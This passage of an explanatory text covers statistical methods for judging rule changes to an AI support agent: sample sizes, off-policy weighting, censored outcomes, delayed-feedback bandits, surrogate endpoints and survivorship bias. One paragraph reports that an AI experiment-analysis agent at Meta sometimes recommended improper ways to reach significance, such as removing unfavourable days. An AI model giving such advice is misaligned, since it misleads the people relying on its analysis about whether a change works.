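The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, which gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where the versions are equally good. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 64% retention from 60%, the company needs 7.85 × 0.4704 / 0.0016, or about 2,300 callers per version. At 1,000 calls a month, it takes 4.6 months to enroll enough callers for both versions, and the last callers' outcomes arrive six months later.

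| Gain over 60% retention | Callers per version | Months of intake | Months until the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 560 | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 points | 2,300 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| 2 points | 9,300 | 18.7 | 24.7 |
| 1 point | 37,500 | 75 | 81 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many callers, because the formula squares the difference. The company would need two years to confirm a two-point gain, and the model and the market may have changed by then.

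A test that is too small can also make a useful rule look useless. Finkelstein and colleagues calculated that their 800 patients were enough to detect a fall in readmissions of 9.6 percentage points. Their confidence interval ran from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of 7.6. This rules out the large benefits reported for some similar programmes, but not a fall of three or four points, which would still matter to a hospital.

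Testing many rule changes raises the risk that a useless one will appear to work. If the company tests twenty changes that do nothing, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these false alarms would point to harm, so the chance of at least one false improvement is 40%. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each change has to pass at 0.25%. Detecting a four-point gain then takes about 4,400 callers per version instead of 2,300.

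The correction works only if the company counts every comparison, including the ones an AI analyst makes for it. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse experiments. Ordinary code calculates every number in its reports, but the agent chooses which analyses to run. In some sessions it recommended improper ways of getting a significant result, such as removing days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked it to search for any seven-day period in which their change looked significant.

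Meta now audits finished sessions for such searches. It also looks for experiments that someone extended after seeing the results, a practice that also raises the false-alarm rate. Daley and colleagues recommend exploring freely to find the cause of a problem, but basing the launch decision on a measure, success criterion and duration chosen before the test starts. For the refund rule, the company could write down "six-month retention, all assigned callers, 2,300 per version" and not look at the results until the last of those callers reaches six months.

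### What the logs can show without an experiment

The company already has a log of past calls in which the agent offered refunds to some callers and not to others. Inverse-probability weighting uses such a log to estimate how a different rule would have performed:

estimated retention = average of (new probability / old probability) × result.

The average covers every call in the log. The result is 1 if the caller stayed and 0 otherwise, and the two probabilities are the agent's chances of taking the recorded action under the new rule and under the old one. A call therefore counts for more if the new rule makes the recorded action more likely.

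This method corrects the comparison in the earlier example, where refunds had no effect but 75% of callers offered one stayed, compared with 50% of the rest. The agent had offered refunds to 70% of 500 long-standing customers and 10% of 500 newer ones. To estimate retention if everyone were offered a refund, the company weights each long-standing customer who got an offer by 1/0.7 and each newer one by 1/0.1. The 280 long-standing and 20 newer customers who stayed after an offer then count as 400 and 200, which makes 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. The same calculation for a rule with no refunds also gives 60%, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

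The estimate is much less precise than 1,000 calls would usually give, because 50 newer customers with offers represent all 500 newer customers. If five more of those 50 had happened to stay, the estimate would have been five points higher. By a standard approximation, the 1,000 logged calls provide about as much information as 175 calls made under the new rule.

If the agent had never offered a refund to a newer customer, the method would have no such cases to weight, and its estimate for offering everyone a refund would fall to 40%, although the true figure is 60%. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) shows that, in general, this error equals the expected result from the actions missing from the log, which is 20 points here. More calls under the same rule would not reduce it. Limiting extreme weights, the usual remedy for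 a noisy estimate, would not reduce it either, because the problem is bias rather than noise, as *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) explains.

When a rule says "always" or "never", the company gets no data on how the actions it excludes would have turned out. A company can prevent this by leaving some randomness in the agent's choices. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) notes that it is enough to keep the probability of every action above a small minimum. The probabilities don't have to be equal. In an example from *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), choosing the more successful actions more often gave far better estimates than choosing all actions equally often, especially with few cases.

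The method also needs accurate probabilities that account for everything that influenced the agent's choice. If tone of voice affected the offers but isn't in the log, the confounding remains. Rerunning a saved call 20 times gives only a rough probability. If none of the reruns produces a refund offer, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 14%. Long conversations make the estimate less reliable because the weights multiply. If a new rule makes each of ten recorded choices twice as likely, the call gets a weight of 1,024.

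Weighting is therefore most useful for small changes to a rule that already left the agent some choice. It can help the company decide which new wording to test, but the company can't learn from a log how customers would respond to an offer the agent has never made.

### Outcomes that are still unknown

Three months into a test, no caller has reached the six-month mark. The callers' outcomes are censored, meaning that they are still unknown because the waiting period has not ended. Excluding these callers would leave no data. Counting everyone who hasn't yet left as retained would favour whichever version started more recently, since its callers have had less time to leave.

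The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each caller for as long as the company has observed them. For each month after the call, it calculates the share of callers still customers at the start who stayed to the end, then multiplies those shares together. Suppose 1,000 people called in each of January, February and March, and it is now the end of April. The company has observed January's callers for three full months, February's for two and March's for one.

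| Month after the call | Customers at the start | Left during the month | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 | 360 | 88.0% |
| Second | 1,760 | 160 | 90.9% |
| Third | 800 | 60 | 92.5% |

The estimated three-month retention is 0.880 × 0.909 × 0.925, or 74%. Counting the callers who haven't left would give 81%. The method assumes that March's callers will behave like January's, which may be wrong if a rival cuts its prices in between. It also gives no estimate beyond the third month, because no caller has completed a fourth yet.

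The company can project further ahead with a completion factor, the share of the eventual total that has usually appeared by a given time. Insurers use these factors to estimate claims that arrive late. If 30% of the callers who leave within six months do so in the first month, and 120 of every 1,000 callers leave in the first month under the old rule, the projected six-month total is 120/0.30, or 400. If 105 leave in the first month under the new refund rule, the projected total is 350, so the new rule appears to save 50 customers per 1,000.

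But the 30% comes from callers under the old rule, and a refund may delay leaving rather than prevent it. If only 26% of the eventual leavers now go in the first month, 105 early departures imply about 404 in total, and the new rule hasn't reduced departures. The first-month figures are the same in both cases, so the company has to follow at least some callers under the new rule for the full six months to find out which is true.

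The difference could also be due to chance. With 1,000 callers per version, the observed difference of 15 first-month departures has a standard error of about 14. Dividing both by the completion factor of 0.30 gives a projected saving of 50 with a standard error of about 47. Completion factors make early numbers look more like final outcomes but add no information about those outcomes.

### Learning while outcomes are delayed

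A fixed test gives half the callers the worse version until it ends. A bandit algorithm tries to reduce that number by shifting callers towards the better version as results come in. Researchers measure its performance by regret, the total expected shortfall compared with choosing the best option every time. If one refund rule retains 64% of callers and another retains 60%, using the worse rule for 100 calls adds four lost customers to the regret.

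Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much delay adds. When each option's results come from a distribution that stays the same over time, they proved that

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ*].

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one, and E[Gᵢ*] is the expected maximum number of its results outstanding at once. With 6,000 calls awaiting an outcome and a four-point gap between two rules, the extra term is at most 0.04 × 6,000, or 240 customers. This added loss from delay does not keep growing as the company handles more calls.

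The result assumes that each outcome arrives with a label showing which decision it belongs to, and that the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Retention breaks the second assumption, because the company can learn of a departure within a week but must wait six months to confirm that someone has stayed. An algorithm that learned from results as they arrived would be trained mostly on failures at first. The company can fix this by holding back every result until the six-month mark.

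If conditions can change arbitrarily, delay raises the bound far more, to (G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1)), where G is the expected maximum number of outstanding results, n is the number of decisions and f is the bound without delay. Since f usually grows with the square root of n, 6,000 outstanding results make the bound about 77 times larger. Joulani and colleagues had no matching lower bounds for bandits, so another algorithm might do better.

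Even the favourable result guarantees little at this company's scale. One of their algorithms, Delayed-UCB1, chooses the option with the highest plausible average given the results so far. If two rules are four points apart, it takes about 61,000 calls, or five years, before the algorithm is guaranteed to do better than always using the worse rule. Algorithms often do better than their guarantees, but a bandit has little to adapt to during the first six months. A fixed random split is simpler and easier to analyse.

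Some companies have even less to work with. The billing department might report that 400 customers left in July without linking them to particular calls. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied rewards that arrive in this way, summed and unlabelled. With K options, T decisions and an average delay of E[τ], they proved a regret bound of order

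√(KT log K) + K E[τ].

This is nearly the same as when every reward has a label. It requires a known average delay, a known upper limit on the delay that is not too large compared with T, and delays that follow the same distribution for every option. If only the average is known, the delay term gains a factor of log T.

The algorithm uses one option for a long stretch, so that most of the rewards arriving then come from that option, before moving to the next. It drops any option that does clearly worse than the others. The refund company would need stretches much longer than six months, and it would be making a before-and-after comparison between them. The proof avoids the usual problem with such comparisons by assuming that average results never change. Recording the rule version for each call takes far less effort and also shows which rule produced each outcome.

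*Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to coding agents. At each turn, the system chooses among several ways of adjusting the model's internal activity. These adjustments are not written rules, but they raise the same problem of assigning credit, because only a total score arrives at the end of the task. If the system uses one option for the whole task, the total can be attributed to that option. It can also switch options during the task using hints, which are predictions of how well each option will do at the next turn. The algorithm is designed to keep the same option throughout some tasks, and it uses the totals from those tasks to correct the hints.

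The main term in their regret bound is √(KV), where V is the sum of the hints' squared errors, with longer tasks weighted more heavily. They also proved that no method can improve on that term by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Better hints therefore reduce regret, but they don't change the bound for using one option per task. The theory assumes that a task's score is the sum of separate scores for each turn, and that a choice at one turn doesn't change the value of later choices. Minsky's objection to dividing credit among interdependent decisions applies here too.

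The switching method solved 65% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while the best fixed setting and the one-option-per-task method each solved 62%. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, it solved 34.8% and the best fixed setting solved 32.6%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. The refund company has no reliable turn-by-turn predictions of retention, so it is better off keeping one rule version for the whole call.

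### When there are too few cases

Many rules apply to only a few calls. If a refund rule for business accounts comes up 50 times a month, detecting a four-point gain would take nearly eight years of calls, and the company has to decide what the rule should be before then.

A company can pool similar rules. If five product lines each have their own refund rule, the company can make the same change to all five, apply it to randomly chosen cases within each line, and estimate one average effect. This works if the change affects the lines in roughly the same way. If it helps in one line and does harm in another, the average could be close to zero and hide both effects.

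It can also shrink its estimates towards zero, on the grounds that most changes to a rule have little effect. A common formula multiplies the measured effect by τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ is the typical size of such changes' true effects and s is the standard error of the measurement. With 500 callers per version, s is 3.1 points. If τ is one point, a measured gain of six points shrinks to about 0.6. With 9,300 callers per version, s is 0.7 points, and a measured gain of two points shrinks to 1.3.

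Shrinkage is especially important for results that pass a significance test. With 500 callers per version, a measured difference must exceed about six points to be significant, so a true two-point gain that passes will look at least three times as large as it is. The formula's weak point is τ, which should come from the company's past experiments. A company that has run only a few will have to guess, and should check whether a different guess would change its decision.

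Testing a larger change is often better than running a longer test. Retention may differ by only half a point between two polite wordings of the same refund offer, which this company could never detect. It might differ by eight points between offering refunds to everyone who asks to cancel and offering none, which the company could detect with a little over a month of calls. The company can also limit the analysis to callers the change could affect, provided it identifies them from information recorded before the two versions diverge. If a rule raises retention from 60% to 80% among a tenth of callers, the effect across all callers is two points and takes about 18,700 calls to detect. Detecting the effect among the affected callers takes only about 160 of them, who arrive within two months.

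Even with these methods, the confidence interval may still run from a loss of three points to a gain of five. The company should then record the question as unresolved, because a later editor may read "no significant difference" as proof that the rule doesn't matter. It can decide on other grounds, such as the cost of the refunds, how easily it could undo the change and whether the rule treats callers fairly.

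## Using early signals before the final outcome is known

The company learns on the day of a call whether the caller agreed to stay. Suppose 70% agree under the old refund rule and 90% agree under a new one that offers everyone a refund. About 60 callers under each rule are enough to detect that difference, and they arrive within four days. Detecting a four-point gain in six-month retention takes almost eleven months. But the faster answer is useful only if a rule that gets more callers to agree to stay also raises six-month retention.

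### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict test for when a medical trial can use an early measurement in place of the outcome it cares about. Among people with the same early signal, the treatment they received must tell us nothing more about the final outcome:

P(outcome | signal, treatment) = P(outcome | signal).

Callers who agreed to stay must be equally likely to remain for six months under either version of the refund rule, and the same must be true of callers who refused.

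Suppose that under the old rule, 75% of those who agree are still customers six months later, compared with 25% of those who refuse. Overall retention is then 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25%, or 60%. If the same two percentages hold under the new rule, the company can trust the early signal, and retention will be 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25%, or 70%.

But the extra callers may take the refund and still leave as often as before. In that case, 900 of every 1,000 callers now agree, but 575 of them stay instead of the expected 675. Of the 100 who refuse, 25 stay, so the total is still 600. Retention among callers who agreed has fallen from 75% to 64%, which violates Prentice's condition. The company can't see this until six months have passed.

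### Combining several signals

A single signal rarely meets such a strict condition. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several signals into one prediction of the final outcome. The company would start with past records and work out how well early facts predict six-month retention, such as whether the caller agreed to stay and whether they used the service in the following month. These records don't need to show which refund rule applied. The company would then test the new rule on randomly chosen callers, predict each caller's retention from their early signals and compare the averages:

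estimated effect = average μ(S, X) under the new rule − average μ(S, X) under the old rule.

Here S stands for the early signals, X for what the company knew about the caller beforehand, and μ(S, X) for the predicted chance that such a caller stays.

In the simplest version, each signal has a fixed weight. Suppose the weights, estimated from past records, are 0.3 for agreeing to stay and 0.4 for using the service in the first month. If the new rule raises the share who agree by 20 points but lowers the share who use the service by 5, the predicted increase in retention is 0.3 × 20 − 0.4 × 5, or 4 points.

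This prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- **No hidden confounding.** No unrecorded factor may influence both the signals and the final outcome. Assigning the rule at random doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't randomize how satisfied or active each caller is. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of free time, which makes people use a streaming service more and also makes them likelier to keep subscribing.
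- **Full mediation.** The rule may affect retention only through the recorded signals. If refunds teach customers to threaten to leave whenever a bill arrives, and no signal captures this, the prediction will miss it.
- **A stable relationship.** Callers with the same signals and background must be as likely to stay in the new test as they were in the past records.

The first two assumptions, together with random assignment, give Prentice's condition. Athey and colleagues use online advertisements to illustrate how a prediction can fail. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a prediction of purchases based on clicks alone will be too high. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

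The company can't test these assumptions from the two sets of records alone, because the past records lack the rule version and the new test lacks the final outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) relaxes the assumption about confounding by using indirect measures of the hidden factor, such as test scores from before a training course to indicate ability. The method still assumes full mediation, but it came close to the experimental results of Job Corps, a US training programme, in cases where the standard index was biased.

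### A test with nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 5,445 people to the programme or to a control group. Athey and colleagues estimated the link between early and later employment from records of 13,725 people in three other places. Over nine years, the programme raised average quarterly employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points.

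| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Nine-year effect predicted by the index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The early gains faded, so using the effect after six quarters as the estimate would have overstated the nine-year effect by more than five points. The index after six quarters was only 0.3 points too low. After two quarters, however, it predicted about half of the true effect, and the researchers could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results.

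The researchers also used those results to check the assumptions directly. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, later results differed by only 0.4 points between the programme and control groups, which is consistent with Prentice's condition. The assumption of a stable relationship failed by a small but statistically clear margin. When the researchers dropped Prentice's condition and kept the other assumptions, the six-quarter data fitted anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so most of the index's precision came from the assumptions.

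*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the two gave indistinguishable estimates of the average effect. But choosing whom to target based on their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice.

### The surrogate paradox

A misleading signal can also indicate the wrong direction for an effect. In the surrogate paradox, a change raises the early signal, and a higher signal improves the final outcome on average, but the change makes the final outcome worse. Suppose a new rule requires the agent to keep calls short. Secure callers, who have little reason to leave, like the shorter calls, but at-risk callers have problems that take longer to sort out.

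| Callers | Number | Change in satisfaction | Stayed under the old rule | Stayed under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 800 | +0.5 | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| At-risk | 200 | −0.5 | 40 (20%) | 20 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | +0.3 | 600 (60%) | 580 (58%) |

Average satisfaction rises by 0.3 points because the secure callers outnumber the others four to one, yet the company loses 20 more customers.

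In this example, satisfaction affects retention only among at-risk callers, where a half-point drop in satisfaction lowers their retention by 10 points. If the effect is proportional, raising everyone's satisfaction by a full point would raise at-risk retention by 20 points and overall retention by 4. Multiplying those 4 points by the 0.3-point rise in satisfaction gives a predicted gain of 1.2 points, but retention actually falls by 2.

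Past records could mislead the company even more. If secure callers usually rate their calls 4 out of 5 and at-risk callers rate them 3, a one-point difference in satisfaction corresponds to a 50-point difference in retention. The same calculation then predicts a 15-point gain in retention.

Bibaut and colleagues describe the same pattern in streaming, where a change could delight people who were never going to unsubscribe while slightly annoying those about to leave. They note that this can happen even with full mediation. If the company can tell before the call which customers are at risk, it can make a separate prediction for each group, which gives the right answer here. If it can't, its prediction could still be wrong.

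Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, worked out how strongly a yes-or-no signal must affect a yes-or-no outcome to rule the paradox out. With random assignment and full mediation, it is enough that

effect of signal on outcome > P(no signal, new rule) + P(signal and good outcome, old rule).

In the earlier refund example, under the new rule 10% of callers refuse to stay, and under the old rule 52.5% both agree and remain. For the company to rule out the paradox, agreeing would have to raise a caller's chance of remaining by more than the sum of these, 62.5 points. The observed gap between callers who agree and those who refuse is only 50 points, and some of it probably reflects loyalty that callers already had, so the company can't rule out the paradox on this evidence.

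### What online platforms have found

Online platforms seldom see an effect change direction. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues reported on a workshop of experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts did not consider reversals a common problem, and they thought published work exaggerates the risk because reversals make more interesting reading. Microsoft researchers, for instance, could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

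Effects change in size more often. A badging feature at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. In an advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

The experts also found it hard to improve on a simple signal, an early reading of the final outcome itself. For the refund company, this would be the share of callers who are still customers after one month. The most detailed evidence comes from the streaming company Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the conclusions from an index based on the first 14 days with those from all 63 days. Across 1,098 changed versions from 200 tests, the two agreed about 95% of the time.

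Of the changes that qualified for launch on the 14-day index, 79% also qualified on the 63-day results. Of the changes that qualified on the 63-day results, 65% had also qualified on the index. None of the changes that qualified on the index had a significantly harmful effect at 63 days.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right 79% of the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also report that 86.5% of the results from the index were non-significant. If both shares are right, at least 7.5% of the conclusions differed, which limits agreement to 92.5%. The 63-day measure is also a daily average that includes the first 14 days, and two months is much shorter than the refund company's six months.

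Netflix may still find it acceptable to miss a third of the good changes, because it can run more tests when each one is shorter. Its researchers estimate that running about 53% more two-week tests would make up for the loss. This argument is weaker for the refund company, which has only 1,000 callers a month to divide among its tests.

The experts named three kinds of change in which reversals are more common. One is a change in how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content. Another is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. Some pricing experiments also reverse. Sigerson and colleagues list several cases involving content quality or relevance:

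| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms, including one against clickbait, from its ranking formula for a random group of users | Higher activity after one month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Lower activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only the notifications it judged relevant | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
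| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

A team that relied on the early results would have kept the change that lost activity and dropped the two that gained it.

Reversals may also be more common than the experts believe. Platforms run long experiments mainly on their most important changes, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They also warn that retention is especially likely to shift after a typical test ends, and is hard to measure early when customers decide only at renewal. If the refund company bills every three months, one-month retention could miss most departures.

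### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In one medical case, a well-founded signal pointed the wrong way. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that encainide and flecainide, which suppress those beats, would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers recruited 2,309 survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and mild or no symptoms. Every patient first tried the study drugs, which included a third drug, moricizine. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned each to an active drug or a placebo.

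After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). Fatal rhythm disturbances and cardiac arrests, which the drugs should have prevented, were 3.6 times as common among patients taking them. The researchers stopped testing both drugs. Everyone in the comparison had responded to treatment at the start, so an initial failure to suppress the extra beats can't explain the deaths.

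The simplest explanation is that the drugs harmed the heart in a way the extra beats did not reflect, which would violate full mediation. But a drug that acts only through the extra beats could also do harm if patients differ in hidden ways. Yin and colleagues repeat an example of this with invented probabilities. The drug makes suppression 62 percentage points more common, and suppression improves survival by 30 points on average, but the drug lowers survival by 5 points. CAST did not establish which explanation was right.

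*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) notes that earlier drug company records on more than 3,000 patients contained no sign of the danger, which emerged only in a randomized comparison with a placebo.

A second trial, CAST-II, continued with moricizine but stopped early because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment, according to the American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010). For this drug, an early count of deaths was a much better guide than the heartbeat readings.

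### Which agent rules are safe to judge early

The Netflix study compared early and later readings of the same measure, whereas doctors in CAST had relied on a different measurement that only predicted deaths. A company that judges a rule by one-month retention risks misjudging the size of the effect and, occasionally, its direction. If it uses satisfaction scores or agreement to stay, the rule may also change these measures without helping to keep customers.

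The workshop dealt mostly with feeds, search and similar services, so its findings apply to agents only by analogy. A rule that corrects a wrong billing date, or tells the agent to look up the customer's plan before answering, resembles the safe cases because it is a small change that helps the agent do the same job more accurately. There is no obvious reason why such a rule would help at one month but do harm at six, so the company can reasonably judge it by one-month retention.

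A refund rule is closer to the pricing experiments, because the company is paying for the customer response it measures. Rules that protect quality resemble Facebook's ranking terms. For example, if the agent stops warning customers about a plan's limits, calls become shorter and more pleasant, but customers discover the limits later. A rule that makes the agent contact customers more often resembles the notification case, since extra messages may bring people back at first but annoy them over the following months.

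For rules like these, the company should wait for at least some six-month results before calling a change a success. It can use early signals to stop a rule that is clearly harmful, such as one that doubles departures in the first month. YouTube's experience suggests that a small early loss is weaker evidence against a quality rule.

A signal that fails in one setting may still be useful in another. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended CAST's findings from heart attack survivors to people with other heart conditions, without direct evidence. If agreement to stay proves misleading for refunds, it might still work for a rule about explaining bills.

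### Checking a signal against past changes

A company can replace some of this guesswork with its own data if it has tested past rule changes on randomly chosen callers and followed the results for six months. For each change, it calculates the effect on the early signal and on retention. It then works out which changes it would have released based on the signal alone and what those releases would have gained or lost.

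In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimated the total long-term gain from several possible launch rules at Netflix, using 123 past tests similar to the ones the company expected to run. A new signal that combined several measures did better than the existing one. Netflix adopted it and had calculated it for 257 tests by the time the paper was written.

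Past experiments are a better guide than ordinary customer records because random assignment balances out the differences in loyalty and free time that make some customers both more active and more likely to stay. Sigerson and colleagues report that in a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave inaccurate estimates of advertising's long-term effects and sometimes got the direction wrong.

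Even experiments can make a useless signal appear to predict retention. If one version happens to get more loyal callers, its satisfaction scores and retention will both look better, although the rule did nothing. Across many small tests, these chance differences create a false relationship between the two. The company can check for this by shuffling the version labels at random, which removes any real effect, and seeing whether the relationship remains. Bibaut and colleagues avoid the problem by randomly dividing each test's participants and taking the signal from one part and the final outcome from another, so that the same callers can't raise both.

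The company can also use the finished tests to check Prentice's condition directly, by comparing callers who gave the same early signal under the old and new rules. If 75% of those who agreed under one version stayed, compared with 64% under the other, the signal doesn't capture an important difference between the versions.

The refund company needs almost five months to enroll 2,300 callers per version in a test, so three years would produce only about six tests with complete outcomes. Each measured difference in retention has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the true effects are usually about one point, the measured difference will sometimes have the wrong sign, making even a good early signal look wrong.

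Six tests are enough to roughly check a simple signal such as one-month retention, but not to support an elaborate index. Sigerson and colleagues note that learning an index from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has components. They also found that signals work well only for changes of the same type, so a record built on wording changes is little help in judging changes to refunds. Companies tend to stop obviously bad tests early, which leaves few failures to learn from.

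Each group of customers is also worth checking separately. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores the reliability of an existing signal and looks for groups in which it fails. In the surrogate paradox example, such a check could reveal the problem if the company's records distinguished at-risk callers from secure ones.

A signal that passes all these checks can still stop predicting the final outcome once the company repeatedly revises its rules to raise the signal. The company should therefore follow the callers in every test for the full six months, even after using the early signal to make its decision.

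## Correcting for outcomes that are never recorded

A company can track callers for six months only if they are in its records. Suppose the support agent has a rule to hand difficult callers to staff, who keep their notes in a separate system. In a month with 1,000 callers, the agent hands over 300. Of the 700 left in its log, 490 are still customers six months later, so the retention rate calculated from the log is 70%.

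The rate for all 1,000 callers could be anywhere from 49% (490 out of 1,000), if none of the 300 stayed, to 79% (790 out of 1,000), if all of them did. These bounds assume nothing about the missing cases. When the company looks up the 300 accounts, it finds that 110 stayed, so the rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

The 70% figure is a case of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remained in view. Waiting helps when outcomes are merely late, but neither waiting nor a larger log corrects this bias. It can also make a useless revision look good. Suppose an editor rewrites the rule so that the agent hands over another 100 callers, 40 of whom would stay whether or not they were handed over. Retention in the log rises from 70% to 75% (450 out of 600), although no customer has behaved differently. The bounds widen to 45% and 85%, which is a good reason to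 report them next to the log's figure.

### Wald's aircraft

In the best-known story about survivorship bias, American bombers in the Second World War were returning with many holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and officers planned to add armour to the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a research group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes with damaged engines were the ones that hadn't come back.

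In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. But his colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the aircraft parts with the most hits, and that Wald had devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

Wald's methods are more useful here than the story. The Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organization, reprinted the memoranda in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. In one invented example, 400 bombers go on a mission and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumed that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes, and that earlier hits did not make the next hit more likely to bring a plane down.

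If a plane survives each hit with probability q, the 68 planes that returned with one hit represent 68/q planes that took one hit. The 29 with two hits represent 29/q², and so on. Since 160 planes did not return undamaged, and all of them must have taken at least one hit,

68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

which gives a q of about 0.85. This is the same idea as inverse-probability weighting.

Wald then compared each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the plane's area. If gunners hit every part in proportion to its area, hits on a part with a smaller share of the holes than of the area must be more often fatal than hits elsewhere. The engines had 19.3% of the hits and 26.9% of the area. Since the overall chance of surviving a hit was 0.85, the chance of surviving an engine hit was 0.85 × 19.3/26.9, or 61%.

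| Part | Share of the plane's area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 85% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 98% |

The calculation depends on the area figures, which don't come from the damage records. Wald pointed out that damage to the returning planes isn't enough to determine where all the planes were hit. If the returning planes have holes in only one half, then either the gunners never hit the other half or every hit there was fatal. He suggested using the spread of the guns, or firing dummy bullets, to work out where hits would fall.

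The company has the same problem if its log contains very few failed calls about billing disputes. Either the agent handles these disputes well or it hands nearly all of them to staff. To find out which, the company needs a count from outside the agent's log, such as the phone system's record of every call and its topic.

### Bail decisions and selective labels

The company could look up the 300 callers because their outcomes existed in another system, but some missing outcomes don't exist anywhere. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have returned to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes data as selectively labelled when earlier decisions determined which cases have observable outcomes. The released defendants are not a random sample, since judges try to release the safer ones and may rely on information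 that isn't in the file.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same difficulty from consulting for a company that made very small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the company could use the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved, because the loan was never made.

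The handover rule creates this problem too. The lookup shows that 37% of the 300 callers stayed after speaking to staff, but not how many would have stayed if the agent had kept the call. The company needs that second figure to decide whether the agent should hand over fewer callers.

D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues that can at least limit the uncertainty. The width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases that the new system would accept and the old one refused. If a proposed rule would have the agent keep 100 of the 300 callers, overall retention is uncertain by at most 10 points, because nothing changes for the other 900 of the 1,000 callers.

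A trial of two existing policies can narrow the bounds. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to strict or lenient loan officers, and wants to know how well an AI system would do if it approved 50 of every 100 applicants. The officers decide on those 50 as follows.

| Officers | Approved | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 28 | 2 |
| Lenient | 35 | 25 | 10 |

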